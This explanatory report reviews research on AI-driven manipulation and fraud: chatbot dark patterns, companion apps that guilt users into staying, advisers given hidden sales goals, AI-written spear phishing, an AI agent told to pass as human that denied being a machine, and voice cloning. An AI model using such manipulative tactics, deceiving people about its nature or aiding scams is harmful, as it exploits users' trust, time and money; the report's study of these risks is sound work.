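*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms" of AI agents that work together and adapt their behaviour to imitate human groups. It cites evidence that AI tools can help propagandists publish more without losing credibility, and that people find AI-written falsehoods more human-like than those written by people. These findings concern the texts themselves, whereas the claim that swarms could shift the beliefs of whole populations is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues write that the eventual impact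 is not predetermined.

Simpler versions have already appeared. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the paper on swarms, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts replied to and reposted one another and promoted suspicious websites. The researchers found them because some had posted messages in which ChatGPT called itself an AI language model. More careful operators would be harder to catch, so the known cases may be a poor guide to how common such networks are.

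Yang and Menczer studied how the accounts behaved but didn't measure whether anyone believed them. The Zurich experiment on Reddit didn't test the effect of a crowd either, because it used a single reply for each post. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same arguments from one apparent stranger and from many.

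## How do dark patterns work inside a conversation?

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually for the designer's benefit. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010 for tricks on websites, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. A chatbot can steer users in a similar way using only words.

### Dark patterns on websites

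For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 11,000 shopping sites and recorded what customers saw. They found 1,818 dark patterns, on about one site in nine. Some sites showed countdown timers for offers that stayed open after the timer ran out. The program examined only text, so the true number was probably higher.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether dark patterns work by offering Americans identity-theft protection that would cost money after a free trial. Participants believed the offer was real. Some saw plain "accept" and "decline" buttons. A mild dark-pattern version recommended accepting, and anyone who declined had to click through a second screen and state that they did not want to protect their data. An aggressive version added forced waits and a confusingly worded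 question.

| Version | Accepted the offer |
|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

More people quit the survey in the aggressive version, so its true rate is probably a little lower than measured. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one mostly didn't. A company may therefore do better with mild pressure, which more than doubled sales at little risk to its reputation.

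### Defaults, scarcity and politeness

Many dark patterns exploit the habit of accepting a default. A shop that adds insurance to every order benefits from customers who assume the shop is acting in their interest. A chatbot can do the same without a pre-ticked box by asking, "Shall I add the insurance?", which makes "yes" the easiest reply.

People also treat scarcity as a sign of value. If a restaurant is nearly full, other diners have probably found it good, and a customer who hesitates may lose the table. A false countdown timer gives the same impression even when nobody else wants the product. But customers may have learned to distrust such claims. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that urging people to act immediately did not increase sales, while hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining worked well.

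A third habit is to avoid being rude. People answer questions, give reasons for refusing and don't usually walk away while someone is talking to them. This habit protects their relationships with people they will meet again. Websites can exploit it only weakly, for example with a button that makes a customer say she likes paying full price in order to decline a discount. A chatbot can exploit it more strongly by sounding hurt when she refuses.

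### What a conversation changes

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of how a shopping assistant might sell more than a web page could. A customer asks for a leather bag. The assistant suggests a fabric one that is slightly more expensive but better for the environment, and asks whether she carries a laptop. When she says yes, it offers a matching sleeve. She says she wants only the bag, and it tells her that other buyers were very satisfied with both and that the offer won't last. She still hesitates, so it offers 10% off the pair, and she buys both.

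The assistant used consensus and scarcity, as a website might, but it chose each message in response to her last one. It used her refusal to decide what to try next. It could also ask her why she said no, which a web page showing a discount can't do.

Conversations are also harder to inspect. Mathur's program could record a shop's pages because most customers saw the same ones. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and the instructions behind it are usually hidden. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues add in *AI Watchdog* (2026) that manipulative replies appear among helpful ones, so users may not know which to examine.

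Some inventive examples come from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, collects examples from interviews, users' chat histories and the researchers' own test conversations. Some users described companions that accused them of not really loving them. One said that such arguments quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". Another companion told a user with a nine o'clock curfew that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

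### What models do without instructions to manipulate

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often models produce dark patterns. They wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour and gave them to 14 models that are now several generations old. Three of the 14 also judged all 9,240 replies.

| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
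|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
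| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of the test conversations, ranging from 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Every prompt was an attempt to elicit a dark pattern, so these figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Some of the categories also stretch the term. A model that distorts a summary has made a mistake, but it isn't obvious who gains from it. Writing something harmful on request may be dangerous without steering the user.

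Kran and colleagues say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test measured what the models wrote, so it can't show what the developers intended. A model might favour its developer's products because of the text it was trained on.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is a newer benchmark that tests current models in longer conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges, on topics from health to homework. One language model played the user, and another judged whether each conversation contained a particular good or bad behaviour. On average, the tested models avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for one. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, avoided it in 68.4% and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 29.8%.

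The results were much worse for behaviours that might make users attached to a chatbot. Models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking or come back in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested for it. They avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%, and remarks that could encourage social isolation in 23.3%. When one user complained that her sister hadn't listened to her, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", although it also said it lacked human empathy.

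These low figures come from few conversations. Each behaviour had three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version, which makes 60 conversations across the ten models, so 1.7% is a single conversation. The judge may also have counted ordinary offers of further help as attempts to keep the user talking.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and reviewers thought that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. But in a small test, removing those instructions reduced the failure rate only from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models seem to have behaved this way fairly readily, even when users had no instructions to provoke them.

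It is less clear how far to trust the judge. Its verdict matched the majority view of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But on four criteria that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. Whether a reply is warm or manipulative is partly a matter of opinion. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it had the second-highest score for avoiding bad behaviour.

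Neither benchmark measured any effect on a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that benchmarks are insufficient because manipulation succeeds only if someone changes their view. *CogManip* (2026), which tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies, has the same limit because it also used simulated users and an AI judge. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether such replies affect them.

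### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what apps do when a user says goodbye and how people respond. Nobody has to say goodbye to an app, but on three chatbot platforms users did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some very long ones. A goodbye signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention, which is worth money to companies that sell advertising or subscriptions.

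The researchers had GPT-4o chat briefly with six popular companion apps, say goodbye and record the reply. They did this 200 times per app and judged the replies themselves.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. The audit can't show whether the other companies wanted these replies. On several apps the researchers talked to popular fictional characters. A model playing a jealous lover may cling to the user because that suits the part, but the company still profits if the user stays.

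To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six scripted replies, most of them taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
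| Said she had one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbed their arm and told them they weren't going | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complained that they hadn't answered her | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Said they were leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Said she existed only for them and begged them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and the researchers found no sign that guilt did, even when Jessie begged. But people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so this doesn't rule out guilt in someone who has talked to a companion every day for a year.

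Politeness seems to have mattered too. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants answered politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Heyselaar found no politeness towards a desktop computer that asked to be rated, but that computer didn't protest when people left. The sample leaves out everyone who closed the chat without replying, so it can't be used to estimate how common politeness was overall.

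In a later experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. So an app doesn't need a long relationship with a user to exploit their curiosity.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 for the arm-grabbing reply, 70 for the begging one, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the curiosity reply. The curiosity reply kept people longest and seemed to do the company no harm, which resembles what Luguri and Strahilevitz found for mild dark patterns. But the neutral goodbye was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and hidden a small backlash against the curiosity reply.

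The harm to users was also small, since even the most effective reply took up less than a minute and a half of their time. That time could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night, though people might also stop falling for the reply.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the Jessie experiment, people lost only time. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people to worse decisions. Its 233 participants were given imaginary problems about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be far too expensive, need a costly subscription or not exist.

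Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the chatbot was told to help the user. A manipulative version had a secret target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points for reaching it, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third version also had a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

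| Chatbot | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the good option | Emotions: switched to a harmful option | Emotions: switched to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral chatbot on money problems, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the manipulative one. The difference between the chatbots is large with either set of figures. Surprisingly many people made a worse choice after neutral advice, and Sabour and colleagues suspect that the neutral chatbot had its own biases.

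The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose. A company could therefore manipulate its customers without knowing any psychology, just by giving the model a goal. Few participants mentioned a hidden motive when they described the chatbot afterwards. On money problems, 13% did so after talking to the manipulative version and 29% after talking to the one with tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

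The set-up made people easy to influence. The products had no brand names, participants couldn't look up reviews, and the needs and budget belonged to an imaginary person. Someone spending her own money would probably be more careful. The chatbot also had each participant's personality scores, which a shop might have to guess.

### Steering shoppers

Werner and colleagues brought the choice closer to real life with a shopping experiment, although the purchase was imaginary. They had people discuss two products with a GPT-4 assistant instructed to favour one of them without lying. They estimate that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The steering also influenced the 61% who noticed it, though somewhat less.

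Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, offered 2,012 American e-book readers a book of their choice from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
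|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average score, in which people who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

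People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so listing these books first had little effect. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a default in a chatbot, and it suggests that position alone has little influence when people are choosing something they care about. Instructing the models to persuade did change people's choices, and all five models followed that instruction about equally well.

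Sponsored books sold best when the model added warnings about the other books or described them flatly. These tactics predicted a sale better than praise, which the models nearly always gave sponsored books. The models also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Customers may have assumed that a book described in more detail was better, much as people trust longer explanations more. However, the models chose their own tactics, so a customer who already liked a sponsored book may have prompted a longer description.

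Sponsorship labels reduced sales by about 6 percentage points, though the drop could be due to chance. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Telling the model to hide its aim protected customers more than warning them did, because the model then pushed less hard.

It isn't clear that these customers lost anything. Before they left, participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. After learning about the experiment, only about 5% more of them took the dollar. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the sponsored books were chosen at random, so a steered customer probably still got a good book. A real seller would have more reason to promote the products that earned it the most, which might be worse or more expensive.

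These experiments suggest that an instructed chatbot can change roughly a third of choices. Salvi and colleagues found a 34-point gap between persuasion and placement, and Sabour and colleagues found a 33-point gap between the manipulative and neutral chatbots on money problems. The measures differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. All the experiments gave people unfamiliar options and little to lose, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would change someone's choice of mortgage.

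Poonsiriwong and colleagues embedded scripted dark patterns in conversations about planning a trip and preparing a presentation. Of their 150 participants, 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. People who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations they were steered toward. The experiment had no group that got the same advice without dark patterns, so some of these people may have followed the recommendations because they thought they were good.

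### Advertising in ChatGPT

Chatbot advertising is now a large business, though its usual form differs from what these experiments tested. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the first ads appeared in ChatGPT in February 2026, in a labelled section below the conversation. OpenAI says that ads don't influence the answers, and subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans don't see them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced ads with pictures in October and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

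If the answers really are independent, these ads most resemble the sponsored placements in the book experiment, which hardly changed what people chose. But they may be better targeted. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model infers what a user wants from several messages before advertisers compete for the space. Users may reveal more about their needs in a conversation than in a search box.

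An advertisement inside the answer would be harder to recognise. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of chatbots that worked personalised ads into their replies, warns that people might not examine such suggestions as carefully as ads on a web page. OpenAI is testing something in between, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) calls "Sponsored Agents". These are chatbots sponsored by a business that a user can talk to after clicking its ad. The user has chosen to talk to a seller and can see who it is. But more than half of Salvi's participants chose a sponsored book even after being warned that the chatbot would promote some of the products. A sponsored agent's influence on customers will probably depend less on its label than on what the business tells it to do.

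## Are scams run by AI more effective than scams run by people?

Unlike a business that sponsors a chatbot, a fraudster has to hide his identity. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information. Swindlers did this by letter and telephone long before computers could write, so the question is whether AI does it better than people or mainly more cheaply.

### The cues that fraud imitates

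Most scams rely on a few cues that are good guides in ordinary life.

| Cue | Why it is usually a fair guide |
|---|---|
| An official sender | Banks and tax offices do write to people, and few people dare to impersonate them |
| A known voice | A voice depends on a person's body and habits, and few people can imitate one well |
| Urgency | In a real emergency, someone who waits for proof may help too late |
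| Small requests before large ones | Both sides can learn how the other behaves before they risk much |
| Weeks of friendly talk | Attention takes time, and people seldom spend it on someone they don't care about |

The first cue is a form of authority, and the last works partly through reciprocity. Urgency also makes checking seem like a harmful delay. A woman who believes her son is in a police cell may feel that spending ten minutes verifying the call would keep her from helping him.

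Psychologists call the use of a small request to win agreement to a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of a group the researchers had earlier asked to display a small sign on the same subject. Later reviews of many such experiments found a much smaller average effect.

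Starting small is sensible when the early steps reveal something about the other person, as when someone lends a neighbour a ladder before lending him a car. But a swindler can control how the early steps turn out. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes fake investment sites that show victims early gains and often let them withdraw some real money. The withdrawal makes the site look honest, but it costs the fraudsters little compared with what they hope to take later.

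### Phishing emails written by AI and by people

A phishing email looks innocent but is meant to get the recipient to click a link or reveal information. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts at this task. The 101 participants, mostly connected with universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing.

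In the control group, 12% clicked the link in an adapted spam email. An email written by human experts got 54% to click, and so did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective, because with about 25 people per group, the true difference could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students of any subject, while the AI tailored each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a 2024 preprint of the same trial, reports that researching and writing a tailored email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes. The AI's emails cost about four cents each.

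*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test at a German university, run as part of its regular security training. All 7,741 employees got a warning that test emails would come in the following weeks. For 100 of them, a researcher with experience of phishing spent seven minutes per person reading public web pages and writing an email. AI did the same for 3,310 others.

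| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The person's tailored emails worked more than twice as well as the AI's, and although there were only 99 of them, the gap is too large to be chance. The researchers used small open models that ran on their own hardware, so the AI was weaker than it could have been. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients, so a current commercial model might close some of the gap.

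Czybik and colleagues say that tailoring by AI almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison favors the tailored emails. Everyone who got a tailored email had some information about themselves online, while most of those who got a generic one did not. Among the smaller groups who had such information but got a generic email, about 6% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who got an email tailored by AI. Both rates are calculated from delivered rather than sent emails. So tailoring may have less than doubled the click rate.

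The AI's emails weren't more effective when it had more information about the recipient. About 12% of people with little or moderate information online clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. When the model had a lot of information, it paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details. The people with the most information online may also have been more careful, although they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than the others.

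A lack of personal detail can also give a scam away. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. The least tailored emails mentioned only the person's workplace, while the most tailored also used the person's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three steps up in tailoring added 2.4 points out of 100 to how convincing workers rated the emails. Each step also raised the odds that they said they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled over all three.

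Participants in this survey knew that every email was fake, so their answers don't predict what they would do at work, but their explanations are more useful. They found an email believable when its details fitted their routine, and suspicious when details were wrong or vague or when the request would normally arrive by another channel. Emails from a named person who mentioned a real colleague also did better than emails from a department. A familiar name may be a stronger cue than an official one, but the AI chose the senders itself, so other differences between the emails may explain the result.

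Older people are a frequent target, but the one trial with them can't show whether AI deceives them better than a person would, because it included no human-written emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes how 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California were sent 268 AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. The rate in the university trial was much higher, at 54%, but the two trials used different kinds of emails, so the gap doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The older volunteers also knew that they were in a study about email and got up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

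All these trials counted clicks or intentions to click. A click can be enough to let an attacker into a computer network, but someone who clicks may still refuse to enter a password or send money.

### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters befriend or court someone online for weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to take part. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff looked for victims and built up their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

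The researchers then tested whether AI could do the befriending. For a week, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained university employee, and the other was an AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to pass as a person. Both kept the conversation platonic and followed similar plans for building trust. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

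Ten participants (46%) installed the app at the AI's request, and four (18%) did so at the human's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust. One called it "a very good listener". Another briefly suspected that such kind replies came from a machine, but believed the AI when it denied this.

The difference in installations amounts to six people, and the partners recommended different apps, with the AI suggesting a productivity app and the human a puzzle. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Unlike real victims, the participants were paid to keep talking and had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI could keep a stranger interested at the start.

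Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. It replied within minutes, remembered earlier conversations and got back in touch after a silence. Its advantage may have come from how much attention it gave rather than from what it wrote. That much attention from a person is good evidence of affection, but a program can give it to thousands of people at once.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The signs must have been noticeable, but people who expected a human had explained them away, for instance by accepting forgetfulness as the reason a partner introduced itself twice.

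### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and artificial speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people and asked them to pick out the artificial clips. The participants were right about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested more recent clones. Listeners recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they heard a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

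The listeners in both studies didn't know the speakers. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a stranger does and might notice a wrong rhythm or an expression he never uses. But the listeners were concentrating on the sound and knew that some clips were fake. Someone who gets bad news by phone is thinking about the news, and the phone line removes some of the detail that might expose a clone.

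A phone scammer also has to answer questions. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) notes that phone scams tend to succeed more often than phishing emails but have been harder to carry out in large numbers, because each call needs a person. Its researchers built an AI caller and tested it on volunteers. According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), this system got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. This shows that an AI can carry on a scam call, but not that it does so better than a practised human caller.

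### Real cases and reported losses

An early case shows how several cues can work together. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer (CFO), asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) of the CFO and other colleagues. Their familiar faces and voices removed the employee's doubts, and the employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers.

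AI agents have also tried to deceive people without a fraudster directing them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 *Incident Report* on one of its own tests.

How much money people lose to AI scams overall is much harder to estimate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime in the United States, was the first to count those that mention AI. PPC Land and iTnews report the main figures, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports those for people aged 60 and over.

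| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Total | Linked to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses of people aged 60 and over | $7.7 billion | $352 million | 4.6% |

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 overall. But about 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums whoever runs them, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a scam more profitable. Older people lost the most money, but AI-linked scams made up about the same share of their losses as of everyone else's.

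The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can't report AI use they didn't notice, and good AI-written text shows no obvious sign of its origin. Other complaints may be wrongly counted as involving AI, for example if someone mistakes a fluent stranger for a bot, or mentions AI because the fake investment was in an AI company.

The interviews with scam workers suggest that the count could miss a lot. All 34 workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operation used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. If that is typical, AI has some part in most romance-baiting scams. But these operations were already making a great deal of money before they had AI, so it would be wrong to blame it for everything they now take. To measure AI's effect, we would need to know how much less they would have taken without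 it, which we can't learn from complaint forms.

Other official figures have the same problem. The FBI puts losses to romance scams at $929 million in 2025 and losses to people impersonating the government at $798 million, and both kinds of fraud are much older than chatbots. AARP reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams. Heiding and Lermen cite FTC data in which older people's reports of costly impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT didn't exist for the first half of that period, so it can't explain any rise in those years.

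Europol, the European police agency, warned in a 2025 assessment that voice cloning and live video deepfakes enable new forms of fraud and extortion (reported by Fortune, 2025). Its 2026 cybercrime assessment found that generative AI is accelerating online fraud, according to a summary by ASIS International. The Irish Examiner's *Interpol* reports that fraud complaints in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025 and that Interpol expects AI to drive further growth. Investigators see cases that researchers don't, so their judgement is some evidence, but we can't tell from a rise in fraud how much of it AI caused.

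### Better deception or cheaper deception?

AI could increase fraud because each of its messages deceives better, or because it makes patient and personal deception cheap. The phishing trials give more support to the second explanation. AI roughly matched human experts in one and did clearly worse than a skilled person in the other, but in both its emails cost a few cents. What a fraudster pays for each person who clicks is

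cost per click = cost of one email ÷ share of recipients who click

In the German trial, an AI email cost about $0.03 and 10% of people clicked, so each click cost about $0.30. If a skilled writer's time is worth $30 an hour (an invented figure), an email that takes seven minutes to write would cost $3.50. At a click rate of 24.2%, each click would cost about $14.50, nearly 50 times as much as with AI. The AI would still be cheaper per click if only one recipient in 400 clicked.

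Personalized scams used to be a danger mainly for people with a good deal of money, but the lower cost of AI emails also makes it profitable to target people with less. Suppose one click in 100 leads to a payment (this figure is also invented). The hand-written emails then make a profit only if the average victim loses more than $1,450, while the AI emails make one if the average loss is more than $30. Heiding and colleagues reach a similar result with their own economic model, in which AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

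But scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that gangs hadn't fully automated the work of befriending victims because trafficked workers still cost less than paying for an AI model. Weeks of conversation need far more computing than one email, and people working under threat cost their captors very little. This may change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. Even then, victims' losses wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of messages, since the gangs still give the final stage to their most skilled people and have to launder the money.

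The WhatsApp experiment is the best evidence that AI also deceives better. But if the AI's advantage was attention, the two explanations are hard to separate, because AI has made constant attention cheap. In the political debates studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over human experts when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The same test would be useful here. If the AI partner sent no more messages than the human one and still got more people to install the app, its words would have to be part of the reason. The test should also have both partners recommend the same app, and use experienced salespeople, who would be stronger opponents than university staff. The models in these trials are at least a generation old, so newer ones may deceive better than the results suggest.

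Cloned voices are a different case, because AI lets scammers imitate a familiar person's voice, which most of them couldn't do before. It is still unclear how much more effective this makes scams. Before voice cloning existed, callers were persuading grandparents to send money by pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. Crying helped, because people don't sound much like themselves when they cry.

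## How large are these effects outside experiments?

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and measured the effect immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, or forget what it told them by the next week. Some psychologists think people are much harder to fool than such experiments suggest.

### Are people gullible?

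Epistemic vigilance means the mental checks people apply to what others tell them. Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term in a 2010 paper and used an evolutionary argument to explain why people must have such checks. Speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners had no defence, believing others would have left them worse off than ignoring them, and people would have stopped listening to one another. Since people still listen, they must be able to filter out enough falsehoods to make listening worthwhile.

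Listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Even preschool children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. People can do this without being constantly suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people don't expect collisions but notice when somebody veers towards them.

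Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, took the argument further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are more likely to err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad, and that mass persuasion mostly fails. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, seems to have increased hostility to Jews where anti-Semitism was already common and to have backfired where it was rare. Mercier also points out that people seldom act on the strangest things they claim to believe. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children, but only one man went there with a gun to free them.

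In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that, on average, advertising and canvassing had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. A more recent commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, which can still decide a close race.

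### What vigilance can't check

People who know little about a subject have little to check a new claim against. A voter who has followed a party for twenty years can use that knowledge to judge a claim about it, but a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug has almost no knowledge to use. She can still judge the speaker by relying on cues such as expertise and warmth, but a chatbot can fake those.

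Costello and colleagues accept that people aren't gullible and that strong arguments move them more than weak ones. They found that AI can promote conspiracy theories about as well as it can refute them. This only partly undercuts Mercier's view, because everyone in the experiments was unsure about the theory. Vigilance may protect settled opinions much better than unsettled ones.

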